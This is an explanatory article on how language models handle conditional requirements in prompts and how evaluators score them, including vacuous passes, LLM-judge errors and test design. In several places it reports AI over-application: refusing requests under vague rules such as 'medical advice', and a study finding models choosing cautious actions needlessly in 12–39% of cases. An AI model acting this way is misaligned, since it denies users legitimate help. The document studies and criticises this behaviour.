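# Conditional requirements in language model tasks: why models struggle with requirements that apply only to some inputs

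## What makes a requirement conditional

A conditional requirement is a property that a task's output should have only when some condition holds. Suppose a language model writes product descriptions from an online shop's listings, and numerical values must be accurate "if mentioned at all". This requirement applies to the description of a 1.7-litre kettle, which must get the capacity right, but not to the description of a linen scarf whose listing contains no figures. The quoted wording comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), by Yang, Shi and colleagues, which studies what happens when developers leave requirements out of their instructions to models.

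A model's *prompt* is the text it receives. In an application, the prompt usually has two parts. The developer writes the *system prompt* once, with the model's role, its rules and descriptions of any tools it can use. The other part, the *input*, changes with each use and might be a customer's question or a product listing. *Instruction following* is a model's ability to produce output that meets the requirements in its prompt. Researchers measure it with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes IFEval as the most widely used benchmark of this kind. One IFEval task is to write an email of at least 500 words that contains two particular keywords, which a short script can check. For requirements that a script can't check, such as whether a description is engaging, researchers have a second language model, called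 an *LLM judge* (LLM stands for "large language model"), read the output and decide.

### A condition paired with an action

A conditional requirement consists of a condition *c* and an action *a*. The condition is a yes-or-no test on the input *x*, and the action is what the output *y* must do or avoid. The requirement applies when *c(x)* is true, and the output then meets it if *a(x, y)* is true. Inputs that meet the condition are the *applicable inputs*, and their share of all inputs is the *relevance rate*. If 300 of a shop's 1,000 listings contain numbers, the condition "the listing contains numbers" has a relevance rate of 30%.

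A *global requirement* applies to every input. Its condition is always true, so people leave the condition unstated. The product-description task has several global requirements. For example, the text must be in English and at least 500 characters long.

Whether a requirement is effectively global depends on the inputs as well as the wording. An instruction to remind users about visas applies to almost every request at an agency that sells only intercontinental trips, but to almost none at a domestic rail planner. Both system prompts could contain the same sentence, and a reader couldn't tell from that sentence how often it matters.

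Some research on instruction following considers only global requirements. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, introduces its constraints with phrases such as "In every reply, abide by this rule". *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) defines the task formally with a function *V(y, k)*, which equals 1 if response *y* satisfies constraint *k* and must equal 1 for every constraint in the instruction. The formula has no term for whether a constraint applies. One can still express a conditional requirement by treating "if *c*, then *a*" as a single constraint, because in logic such a statement is true whenever *c* is false. But then a 1 can mean either that the model carried out the action or that there was nothing to carry out (a *vacuous pass*).

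### Conditions on the input and conditions on the output

The conditions so far have been facts about the input, such as whether the listing contains numbers or the trip crosses a border, and they are settled before the model writes anything. Other conditions concern the output. Yang and colleagues also include a code-explanation task that requires the model to clearly explain any technical jargon it uses. We can't tell from the code whether this requirement applies, because that depends on what the model writes. The test therefore becomes *c(x, y)*, and two models given the same input can face different requirements. Qi and colleagues count both kinds of requirement as conditional, and their example of an output condition is a formatting rule for Markdown that applies only if the response uses Markdown.

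The numbers requirement can go either way. "If mentioned at all" might mean "if the listing mentions any" or "if the description mentions any". Four invented cases show where the readings part:

| Listing | Description | Condition on the input | Condition on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, 1.7 litres | "Holds 1.7 litres" | Met | Met |
| Kettle, 1.7 litres | "Holds 1.5 litres" | Not met | Not met |
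| Kettle, 1.7 litres | "Holds enough for the whole family" | Not met | Does not apply |
| Scarf, no figures | "A generous 180 cm long" | Does not apply | Not met |

As the third row shows, a model that leaves out every number can never violate the requirement if the condition is on the output. The grammar of the sentence probably favours this reading, but a shopkeeper who wants customers to know how much the kettle holds will not want that number left out. If the condition is on the input, the model can no longer avoid the requirement by leaving out the numbers it was given, but the requirement does not cover a length that the model made up for the scarf. A developer who cares about both problems needs one requirement to include the figures in the listing and another to state only figures that the listing supports.

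A model can avoid having to explain jargon by not using any. This is harmless, because a beginner reading about code would want an answer without jargon. So it is safe to make a requirement depend on a condition in the output when the developer would be content for that condition never to hold.

### Four outcomes

A model must decide whether the condition holds before it can act correctly on a conditional requirement. This decision, the *condition check*, may appear as an explicit step in the output or be evident only from what the model does. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the condition holds and whether the model applies the requirement.

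| | The model carries out the action | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition holds** | Carried out when applicable | Missed application |
| **Condition does not hold** | Over-application | Rightly left alone |

Missing a conditional requirement and applying it where it isn't needed are rarely equally harmful. If a trip advisor forgets to mention a visa to a traveller who needs one, the traveller may be turned back at the airport, while a visa warning on a trip from Paris to Lyon only adds an unnecessary sentence. Over-applying a rule to refuse certain requests does more harm, because it turns away people with legitimate questions.

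### Conditions that nobody wrote down, or wrote vaguely

To place an output in the table, one has to know the requirement's condition, which real requirements often leave unstated. In Yang and colleagues' trip-advisory task, one requirement is that the output should highlight visa or entry rules for the suggested destinations. The sentence contains no "if", although Yang and colleagues note that the requirement applies only to international travel. Another item on the same list is a section of safety guidelines "specific to solo traveling". Taken literally, that section belongs in every itinerary, including one for a family of five. A human reader fills in the missing condition without noticing, and the developer is relying on the model to fill in the same one.

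When a condition is unwritten, the prompt states the action but not what triggers it. This differs from an unstated requirement, which the developer wants but has left out of the prompt entirely. Qi and colleagues encountered unwritten conditions often enough that, when they had a model extract rules from the system prompts of real applications, they instructed it to infer any missing condition and rewrite the rule in "if, then" form. Guidance on writing specifications from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2022) includes the rule "State applicability conditions explicitly", and another that each specific action should have a single condition.

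Vague conditions are harder to spot because the requirement appears to state a condition. The trip advisor should refer to local regulations or park rules "when applicable", but the prompt doesn't specify when they apply. The model must decide, an LLM judge must decide again when it scores the output, and the two can disagree without either having misread anything. Requirements engineers know these phrases well. Altium, which makes circuit design software, calls them escape clauses in its documentation and lists "where possible", "if necessary" and "as appropriate" among those to avoid. Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, call them loopholes. Their example is a property that software should have "as far as possible", which leaves room for subjective interpretation and can cause serious trouble when the customer has to accept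 the finished product.

### "If" and "only if"

Even a precise condition can leave unclear whether the model may take the action when the condition is false. Read strictly, "If the destination is abroad, mention visa rules" allows the model to mention visas on a domestic trip, because the sentence covers only foreign trips. Many people would also hear "and otherwise don't". Logicians write the strict reading as *c* ⇒ *a*, where the condition is *sufficient* for the action, and the stronger one as *c* ⇔ *a*, where it is also *necessary*. Over-application breaks the requirement only under the stronger reading.

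In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) surveyed 104 people who work with requirements professionally. Each respondent read twelve conditional sentences and said what follows in each case if the first event does not occur. Of the 1,248 answers, 51% were that the sentence does not define this, and 46.9% were that the second event does not occur either. The remaining 2.1% were for an option the researchers had included to catch careless readers.

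Respondents disagreed about whether a condition was necessary as well as sufficient, even when the subject was familiar. On four sentences about an automatic car door, 54.3% of answers treated the condition as both. On four sentences from NASA and European Space Agency documents, which few respondents would have known much about, 53.1% of answers treated it as "only sufficient". Respondents were divided on this question whether the keyword was "if", "when", "while" or "after", although most took "while" to mean that the two events happen together.

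Nearly all the respondents worked in Germany and read English as a second language, and the researchers found them largely through their own contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for other groups. The survey also tested people, not language models. Still, since professionals split almost evenly, there is little reason to assume that any given reader of a prompt will pick the meaning its writer intended. How a reader interprets the condition also affects whether tests catch over-application, which shows up only when the condition does not hold. Fischbach and colleagues point out that a test designer who takes the condition as merely sufficient may write only positive tests, in which the condition holds.

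One way out is to fix the meaning by convention. At the engine maker Rolls-Royce, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, a paper from 2009, rewrote part of an airworthiness regulation for aircraft engines using five sentence templates:

- With no keyword, the requirement is always active: "The control system shall prevent engine overspeed".
- *When* introduces an event. When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system shall switch it on.
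- *If ... then* is for unwanted events. If a flag reports a fault in the computed airspeed, then the control system shall use a modelled airspeed.
- *While* introduces a state. While the aircraft is in flight, the control system shall keep fuel flow above a set rate.
- *Where* introduces an optional feature. Where the control system includes overspeed protection, it shall test that protection before the aircraft departs.

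The template without a keyword is a global requirement. The other four are conditional, and in all of them the condition comes before the action. The numbers requirement instead puts its condition, "if mentioned at all", at the end. *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (2023) lists this order as a defect because it can make the condition vague. Mavin and colleagues also settle the "only if" question by stipulating that the system must produce the response "if and only if the preconditions and trigger are true".

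That works for readers who know the convention, but others may read the condition differently. Fischbach and colleagues take their survey results as evidence against the assumption that a condition is always necessary as well as sufficient. They advise writing out the negative case with an "else". Mavin and colleagues do something similar where a mistake could be catastrophic. One of their requirements is that when the pilot commands reverse thrust on the ground, the control system shall enable the thrust reverser. A separate requirement is that the system shall inhibit the thrust reverser when the pilot gives the same command in flight, so readers don't have to infer this from the first requirement.

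### Exceptions

"Unless" also introduces a condition, but the requirement applies when that condition is false. For example, if a product description must avoid comparisons with other brands "unless specified in the context", the ban applies whenever the context does not call for a comparison. In general, "do *a* unless *e*" means "do *a* if not *e*". If the rule already had a condition *c*, *a* is required when *c* holds and *e* does not.

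Exceptions are usually rare, so a rule with an exception often has a relevance rate close to 100% and looks global until the exception occurs. A model that overlooks a rare condition fails to apply a rule (missed application), while a model that overlooks a rare exception keeps applying a rule that no longer holds (over-application). An exception can also be vague, as in a published prompt for explaining code that tells the model to avoid jargon "unless absolutely necessary". And if a rule bans comparisons unless the context mentions a rival brand, it is unclear whether a mention makes the comparison compulsory or merely allowed.

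### Three rules from deployed prompts

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) gives three patterns of conditional rule from deployed prompts. All three have an explicit "otherwise" or "else", so applying the rule when its condition isn't met is clearly an error. The patterns differ in how hard the condition is to check.

The easiest example of a conditional requirement is a rule for large orders. The condition is that the order total exceeds a limit, and the action is to flag the order. Otherwise, the model approves it. Checking the condition is arithmetic, though someone still has to decide whether the total includes shipping.

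One customer-service rule routes a message to billing if the user mentions a refund, and to support otherwise. Thavarasa and Sukumar classify this condition as the intent of the message, but as worded, the rule depends only on whether the user mentions a refund. "I don't want a refund, I want it repaired" mentions one, so the rule sends it to billing, although the customer needs support.

A condition can also depend on the request's topic, as in the rule to refuse requests for medical advice and answer all others. It can be unclear whether a request falls under a topic. For example, a question about how much coffee is safe to drink in a day may or may not count as a request for medical advice. Whether refusing it is correct or an over-application of the rule depends on what the developer meant by "medical advice", which the rule doesn't define.

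## How to score a requirement that often does not apply

Suppose a trip advisor answers 100 requests, 20 of them for trips abroad, and mentions visa rules in 10 of those 20 answers. It never mentions visas for domestic trips. Its score on the visa requirement is 90% if the scorer counts the 80 domestic trips as passes, or 50% if the scorer leaves them out.

### Counting inapplicable inputs as met

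Yang and colleagues told their LLM judge to return "True" whenever a requirement did not apply. On that rule the advisor passes on the 80 domestic trips and on 10 of the foreign ones. If *r* is the relevance rate and *s* is the share of applicable inputs on which the model carries out the action, the score is

(1 − *r*) + *r* × *s*

which here is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. An advisor that never mentions visas would still score 80%, and every one of those passes would be vacuous.

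The 90% is the share of customers whose answer did not break the requirement, which an agency may well want to know. But it is a poor measure of whether the model can do what the requirement asks, because when the condition rarely applies, the score is high whatever the model does.

A fixed pass mark makes this worse. Yang and colleagues say that a model has "guessed" an unstated requirement if it scores at least 98%. How well the model must do on applicable inputs to reach 98% depends on the relevance rate:

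| Relevance rate | Share of applicable inputs the model must get right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 2% | 0% |

A requirement that is relevant to 2% of inputs therefore passes even if the model misses it every time.

Vacuous passes can also get into results by accident. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied coding agents, which are models that edit software projects. Developers leave these agents instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, and the researchers had a language model write a script to check each one. Of the 4,123 scripts they accepted, 62.3% returned "True" on changes that touched no relevant files. Such scripts tend to search for a violation and report compliance if they find none, so a rule about naming Python methods passes on a change that only edits a configuration file.

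Voria and colleagues therefore first filtered out changes that did not touch the type of file the instruction concerns. The filter is coarse, since a Python change that adds no methods still passes it and probably counts as compliance.

### Leaving inapplicable inputs out

Qi and colleagues exclude a constraint from scoring when its condition isn't met. The advisor then scores 10 out of 20, or 50%, and one that never mentions visas scores 0%. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, a 2026 study, does the same with medical answers by dividing 100 points among the criteria that apply. One answer had seven applicable criteria, of which it met one, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of 35.71. If the rubric had contained three more criteria that didn't apply, and the researchers had counted them as met, the same answer would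 have scored 55.

The problem can return when a benchmark pools its requirements into a single figure. If a model meets a global requirement on all 100 inputs but misses a conditional one both times it applies, the pooled score is 100 out of 102, or 98%. Qi and colleagues pool constraints this way in their overall success rate, although they also report conditional constraints as a group. Scoring each requirement separately avoids the problem.

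### Reporting the two errors separately

Both of these methods ignore what the model does when the condition is false. The alternative is to report two error rates. The missed-application rate is the share of applicable inputs on which the model fails to act, and the over-application rate is the share of inapplicable inputs on which it acts anyway. Here are four invented advisors, each with 20 foreign trips and 80 domestic ones:

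| When the advisor mentions visas | Score if domestic trips count as met | Score without domestic trips | Missed application | Over-application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On half the foreign trips | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Never | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| On every trip | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| On all foreign trips and no others | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both single-score methods give the last two advisors perfect scores, even though one advisor warns travellers about visas for the domestic trip from Paris to Lyon.

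*RuleWeaver* (2026) comes close to reporting both missed application and over-application. It gives a model a scenario, a question and a pool of rules, some of them irrelevant. *Recall* is the share of relevant rules that the model cites, so low recall indicates missed application. *Precision* is the share of cited rules that the model applies correctly. It falls when the model cites an irrelevant rule or misapplies a relevant one, so it doesn't directly measure over-application.

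*Learning When Skills Work* (2026) tests agents on cases where a condition holds and cases where it doesn't, then combines the results into one accuracy figure. An agent is right if it acts when the condition holds or refrains when it doesn't. The four advisors would score 90%, 80%, 20% and 100%. This method gives a low score to the advisor that mentions visas on every trip, but the one that never mentions them still gets 80% because most of the trips are domestic.

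### Inputs where the condition nearly holds

Random domestic trips are a weak test of over-application because few of them could be mistaken for foreign ones. A New Yorker's holiday in Hawaii could be mistaken for a foreign trip because it involves a long flight over an ocean. If two of the 80 domestic requests are like this and the advisor wrongly mentions visas in both, its over-application rate is 2.5%, which looks like an occasional slip. A test with 20 such requests would show that the advisor makes this mistake every time.

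*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) includes near misses by design. Its prompts contain an artificial rule, such as classifying a patient's note as urgent if it mentions the code word "saffron" anywhere. Near-miss cases add a similar word that should have no effect, such as "satin" alongside "velvet". Some notes meet the condition but may appear not to. One describes a minor sunburn "without tagged saffron blistering", which still counts because the rule covers any mention of the word.

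A test of the visa requirement also needs both kinds. The drive from Detroit to Windsor, Ontario, takes only minutes but crosses a border. For the requirement about accurate numbers, a useful near miss would be a listing whose only digits are in the product's name. The results should list near misses separately, since they make up a much larger share of the test than of real requests.

### How many applicable inputs a test needs

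A test with 100 inputs sounds reasonable, and it is the number that Yang and colleagues used for each task. At a relevance rate of 20%, though, only about 20 of those inputs say anything about missed application. If the model carries out the action on half of them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. A random draw of 100 inputs could also easily contain just 12 applicable ones, which would widen the margin to 28 points. Even a perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a model that misses the requirement 14% of the time.

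Real projects can provide even less evidence. About half of the instructions for which Voria and colleagues had a working script applied to none of the changes. Among the rest, the median instruction had three applicable changes, and 26.3% had exactly one, so their score could only be 0% or 100%. The researchers found that agents followed most instructions either always or never, and they checked whether the small number of applicable changes explained this. When they counted only instructions with at least five applicable changes, the share that was always or never followed fell only from 91.7% to 86.2%, so most of the pattern remained.

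Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 applicable inputs, which means 480 random ones at a relevance rate of 20% and 4,800 at a rate of 2%. Sampling on the condition, by picking 100 foreign trips and running the model on those, requires far fewer inputs. The proportion of foreign trips in the test doesn't affect the missed-application rate, because that rate concerns only applicable inputs. The proportion does affect any overall pass rate, so the relevance rate has to come from a separate random sample.

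The method used to find the foreign trips affects the score, because a keyword search for "visa" would return travellers who had already asked about visas, and those are the easiest cases for the model.

Choosing inputs to trigger the condition works less well when the condition depends on what the model writes. Someone testing the requirement to explain technical jargon can choose code that is likely to prompt jargon, but the model may still not use any. A model that uses jargon in two answers and explains it both times scores 100%, while one that uses it in 50 answers and explains it in 45 scores 90%, but the second score is based on far more evidence. Scores should therefore include the number of applicable cases alongside the percentage.

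### The judge has to check the condition too

An LLM judge scoring a conditional requirement also has to check whether the condition holds. If the rule is "If X, do Y" and Y is missing, a judge given only the output can't tell whether the model failed to follow the rule or X was false. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) calls this "counterfactual blindness" and leaves conditional instructions out of its study of LLM judges for this reason. Giving the judge the input as well solves the problem when the condition concerns something in the input, such as a trip's destination.

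Evaluators usually judge in two steps, first whether the requirement applies and then whether the output meets it. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o split each conditional constraint into a yes-or-no question about the condition and a constraint with the "if" removed. Yang and colleagues had one model draft an evaluation plan for each requirement and a second model follow it. If the requirement was conditional, the plan's first step was to check whether it applied. Their judge returned "True" both when the output met the requirement and when the requirement didn't apply. Recording the answers to the two steps separately would show how many of the passes came from requirements that didn't apply.

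Even a small error rate in the first step can distort the score. Suppose the advisor mentions visas on half of the foreign trips and the judge mistakes 5% of domestic trips for foreign ones. With 100 requests and a relevance rate of 20%, these mistakes add four false failures to 20 real cases, and the score with inapplicable inputs left out drops from 50% to 42%. With 1,000 requests and a relevance rate of 2%, they add 49 false failures to 20 real cases, and the score drops to about 14%.

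Judges are wrong more often than that on some yes-or-no questions. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested their scoring software on 100 chatbot conversations with reference labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time when asked whether an answer was factually accurate. Recognising a foreign trip should be easier than judging accuracy, but recognising a request for medical advice may not be.

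Yang and colleagues report that their judge agreed with a human annotator on 95.6% of 1,095 verdicts. They sampled up to ten passes and ten failures for each requirement. This sampling suits global requirements, but is less suitable for conditional ones. For the advisor at the start of this section, 80 of the 90 passes are vacuous, so about nine of the ten sampled passes would be domestic trips. Reviewing them would test whether the judge can recognise a domestic trip, but would show almost nothing about whether it can recognise an adequate visa warning.

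Running the judge several times does not replace a human check, because a judge can consistently give the same verdict on a condition it never properly checked. The judges in Shergadwala's study gave the same verdict in more than 99% of repeated runs, but their justifications varied. On instructions that required counting words, the most common justification sometimes appeared in only about 19% of runs.

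### When the judge can't tell whether absence is a failure

Two-step judging depends on the judge recognizing that a requirement is conditional. Yang and colleagues' requirement for a section on solo travel safety doesn't say that it applies only to solo trips. If 5% of trips are solo and the advisor includes the section for exactly those, a judge that takes the requirement literally scores the advisor 5%, while one that infers the condition scores it 100%. Leaving a condition unwritten can therefore lower a requirement's score, whereas vacuous passes raise it.

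Adding "if applicable" to a requirement doesn't settle when it applies. The phrase appears in 13 of the 20 requirements for a health-advice task in the same study. One requires step-by-step instructions for emergency procedures such as CPR. It takes medical judgement to decide whether an answer to someone with occasional chest pain should include these instructions.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a second judge to review only the failures. This judge rejects a failure if the check relied on a hidden requirement or if the instruction was underspecified. The review removes some unfair failures but leaves any undeserved passes in place, so it can raise scores but never lower them.

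It also helps to let the judge mark a case as undecided. Rao and Callison-Burch's software has a "cannot assess" verdict for answers that don't give the judge enough information, and users choose how it affects the score. The same verdict would suit cases where it is unclear whether the requirement applies, if it is kept separate from "does not apply". One can then calculate the score twice, treating the undecided cases first as applicable and then as inapplicable. If the two scores are far apart, the requirement needs rewriting before anyone uses it to compare models. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that unstable verdicts are a sign of an ambiguous requirement.

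### Judging many requirements at once

Giving a judge the whole list of requirements is cheaper than asking about each one separately. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) did this for 600 customer queries. Its judge was told to find every rule in the system prompt, including implied ones, and then "Only enforce rules that are relevant and sensible" for the query. Some rules were conditional, such as asking a single clarifying question if the user's question is unclear. The judge was told to leave any rule that didn't apply out of its list of violations.

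Tripathi and colleagues then counted the violations, which ranged from 660 to 1,330 per model, or about 1.1 to 2.2 per answer. We can rank the models by these counts because they all answered the same queries. But we can't use them to calculate how often a model breaks a rule that applies, because there is no count of applicable rules to divide by. The word "sensible" also lets the judge excuse violations of rules that did apply.

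A judge model's verdict on a rule can change when it is given more rules to check at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked this as a violation of the rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but not when given all the rules together.

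Depending on the judge, 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the judges were almost always more lenient when they saw the full set. Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on the whole set with the strictest of its verdicts on the separate rules. These differed in roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules and in 40–80% when there were 57.

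We would expect some of that increase by chance. If a judge wrongly flags each rule 2% of the time, independently, then 57 separate verdicts will include at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations. But random errors would make verdicts on individual rules harsher about as often as more lenient, and that isn't what happened.

The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so the lenient ones aren't necessarily wrong. Some of the largest shifts were on rules such as "Be creative", which arguably don't matter in every conversation. A judge given only this rule may mark down a plain answer to a factual question, while a judge also given the other rules may correctly treat creativity as unnecessary there. The leniency also affected some rules meant to hold without exception, where it is more worrying.

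Liao and colleagues tried three remedies. Making the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced inconsistency for three of the six models and increased it for two. Training one judge to agree with its own separate verdicts cut its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. For the third, they had a model rewrite the rules. The two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations newly consistent and about 4% newly inconsistent. Both rewrites stated explicitly when a rule doesn't apply and added an order of priority.

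### A test set and a score sheet

If a condition concerns the input, having people decide whether it holds before any model produces an output reduces most of these problems. Every model is then tested on the same applicable inputs, and the judge only has to assess whether the model did what the requirement asked.

1. Write down the condition and the action, and decide whether acting when the condition is false counts as an error.
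2. Draw about 300 real inputs at random and label each one as applicable, inapplicable or unclear. This gives the relevance rate. If many are unclear, rewrite the condition and label them again.
3. Collect about 100 applicable inputs, 100 ordinary inapplicable ones and 40 near misses. Include some applicable inputs that don't look applicable.
4. Run the model on all of them and ask the judge whether each output carries out the action, without asking whether it should have.
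5. Have a person check about 50 of the judge's verdicts, drawn from all four combinations of condition and action.

If the condition concerns the output, the judge still has to answer both questions for each output, and the person should check both answers.

A score sheet for the visa requirement might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals calculated with Wilson's formula, which works better than the simple margin of error when counts are small.

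| Measure | Count | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance rate | 60 of 300 | 20% | 16–25% |
| Unclear whether the condition holds | 9 of 300 | 3% | 2–6% |
| Missed application | 38 of 100 | 38% | 29–48% |
| Over-application, ordinary inputs | 3 of 100 | 3% | 1–8% |
| Over-application, near misses | 14 of 40 | 35% | 22–50% |
| Judge agrees with a person | 47 of 50 | 94% | 84–98% |

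This advisor omits the visa rules on more than a third of the trips that need them, and it often wrongly includes them for domestic trips that resemble foreign ones. If the requirement counted as met on trips where it does not apply, the advisor's score would be 92%.

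## Requirements the prompt leaves out: what models do and how to find them

If the system prompt for a travel advisor leaves out visas, the model may still mention them, because it can guess what travellers need. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models guess requirements that apply only to some inputs less than half as often as they guess requirements that always apply. Yang and colleagues released the paper in 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

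### The guessing experiment

For their experiment, Yang and colleagues assembled 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Of the 60 requirements, 24 (40%) were conditional and 36 were global. Each prompt had a one-line description of the task followed by ten of that task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in ten prompts and was missing from ten others.

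They ran the prompts on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, with 100 test inputs per task. For each model and each prompt that left out a requirement, they counted the requirement as guessed if at least 98% of the outputs met it. This gave 720 cases for conditional requirements and 1,080 for global ones.

| Type of requirement | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Global | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
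| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |

These figures measure how well models guess requirements that the prompt leaves out. A model that omitted visa rules did not violate any instruction, and it might well have included them if told to. The figures therefore don't measure how often models follow a conditional requirement that the prompt states.

The guesses also varied from prompt to prompt. A model's score on an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. The prompts for a task differed only in which other requirements they listed, so adding or removing one instruction could change whether the model met an unrelated requirement. Scores on the requirement to include a section on solo travel safety, for example, varied a lot.

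Yang and colleagues also ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much each factor contributes to differences in scores. Conditional requirements scored 0.09 lower than global ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and the standard deviation of their scores was 0.017 higher. Both figures combine cases where the prompt stated the requirement with cases where it didn't, so they don't measure only how well models guess unstated requirements.

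A more relevant part of the analysis measures how much a requirement's score rises when the prompt states it, and finds that the increase differs between conditional and global requirements. The evidence for this difference is weaker, significant at the 5% level but not at 1%, and the reported statistic doesn't show which kind gains more.

The researchers repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning. Models met requirements 83.6% of the time when the prompt stated them and 59.5% of the time when it did not, and they guessed 25.1% of the unstated requirements. Global requirements were again easier to guess, but the study gives no separate figure for conditional ones. Such a figure would be hard to interpret because most of the health requirements include the words "if applicable", but only one of the 20 lesson-plan requirements does. Comparing conditional requirements with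 global ones would therefore largely mean comparing health advice with lesson plans.

### Corner cases and trained habits

Yang and colleagues suggest that conditional requirements, such as warning a traveller about weather that could affect their plans, often describe corner cases that are hard to predict. Format requirements are much the same from task to task, and the researchers think companies have therefore built them into models during *post-training*, the stage that teaches a model to behave as an assistant.

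Format habits can explain only a small part of the gap. Five of the 60 requirements concern format, and judging by the published lists, all five are global. Without them, the guess rate for global requirements would fall from 53.2% to about 50%, still 27 points above the rate for conditional ones.

Many of the other global requirements nearly restate the task. A model asked to explain code will probably explain its purpose, and one asked for a product description will mention the product's features. The instruction "provide personalized travel recommendations" gives much less indication of what to do when a place name is ambiguous. Global requirements would therefore be easier to guess even if models had no particular difficulty with conditions.

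### How the choice of requirements affects the gap

The way the researchers collected the requirements could also have produced some of the gap. They took 21 from existing prompts, one for each task. Another 14 came from asking GPT-4o to brainstorm ways a model could fail. For the remaining 25, they ran three small models on training inputs and had GPT-4o suggest requirements based on the mistakes. Human annotators then kept the ones they considered important.

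The last method selects requirements because models failed them. Those models were not in the main test, but they included smaller models from the same families as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which may well have similar weaknesses. A low guess rate for these requirements is therefore partly a result of how they were selected.

| Source | Requirements | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Existing prompts | 21 | 65.2% |
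| Brainstorming | 14 | 40.0% |
| Error analysis | 25 | 21.5% |

Only three of the 21 requirements from existing prompts were conditional, so the other 21 conditional requirements came from brainstorming and error analysis. Even if models guessed conditional and global requirements equally often within each source, the different mix of sources would produce a gap between the two. The gap would be about 14 points if the conditional requirements were spread evenly over brainstorming and error analysis, but it could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points depending on how they were divided.

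The actual gap is 30 points, so the sources could account for most of it but not all. The adjustment may also remove too much, because if models really do miss conditional requirements more often, an analysis of their errors will turn up more conditional requirements.

The analysis of variance includes the source as a factor and still finds a clear effect of being conditional, which is evidence against selection as the whole explanation. However, only three conditional requirements come from existing prompts, so there is little to compare outside the two sources that involved looking for failures. The analysis also uses several scores for each of the 60 requirements, from different models and with the requirement stated or unstated. These scores are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent scores would.

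A cleaner test would use requirements chosen before anyone had seen a model fail, such as ones taken from a travel agency's staff handbook.

### Two scoring problems that pull in opposite directions

Vacuous passes raise the scores of conditional requirements but not of global ones, so they make the gap between the two look smaller than it is. Suppose global requirements average 90% and conditional ones 81%, and the conditional ones apply to half the inputs and pass automatically on the rest. The conditional score on applicable inputs is then 62%, so the actual gap is 28 points rather than 9.

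Unwritten conditions can make the gap look larger, because a judge that overlooks the condition will fail sensible outputs. Each of the 24 conditional requirements makes up an equal share of the conditional cases, or about 4 points of the guess rate. These errors could explain an entire 30-point gap only if the judge wrongly failed at least eight of the requirements in every case.

That seems unlikely. Most of the conditional requirements on the published lists signal their condition with a word such as "if" or "any", so the judge should usually have been able to tell whether they applied. The solo travel requirement is an exception, but if the researchers classed it as global, as its wording suggests, a literal judge would have made the gap smaller.

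On balance, the gap is probably real, but 30 points is a poor estimate of its size. It also says nothing about over-application.

### Newer models often guess too much

In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on similar unstated constraints, both when they applied and when they didn't.

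The researchers wrote 100 pairs of scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. The scenarios in one pair differ only in whether the object is a lamp or a couch, which is too heavy to carry. Human raters had to agree on the right action in both versions. The researchers fixed the scenarios before running any model on them, so the selection did not depend on what models got wrong.

| | Missed application | Over-application |
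|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% |

All ten models in the test made the second error more often than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the constraint applied, but took the cautious action in 18% of trials where there was no reason to.

The results are consistent with the low guess rate in the earlier experiment, because the tasks are very different. A question with two options strongly suggests that the model should look for a reason to prefer one, while a request for a week in Vietnam doesn't suggest that the answer should cover visas. But the results show that a model that meets an unstated requirement on the inputs where it applies may just be cautious on all inputs.

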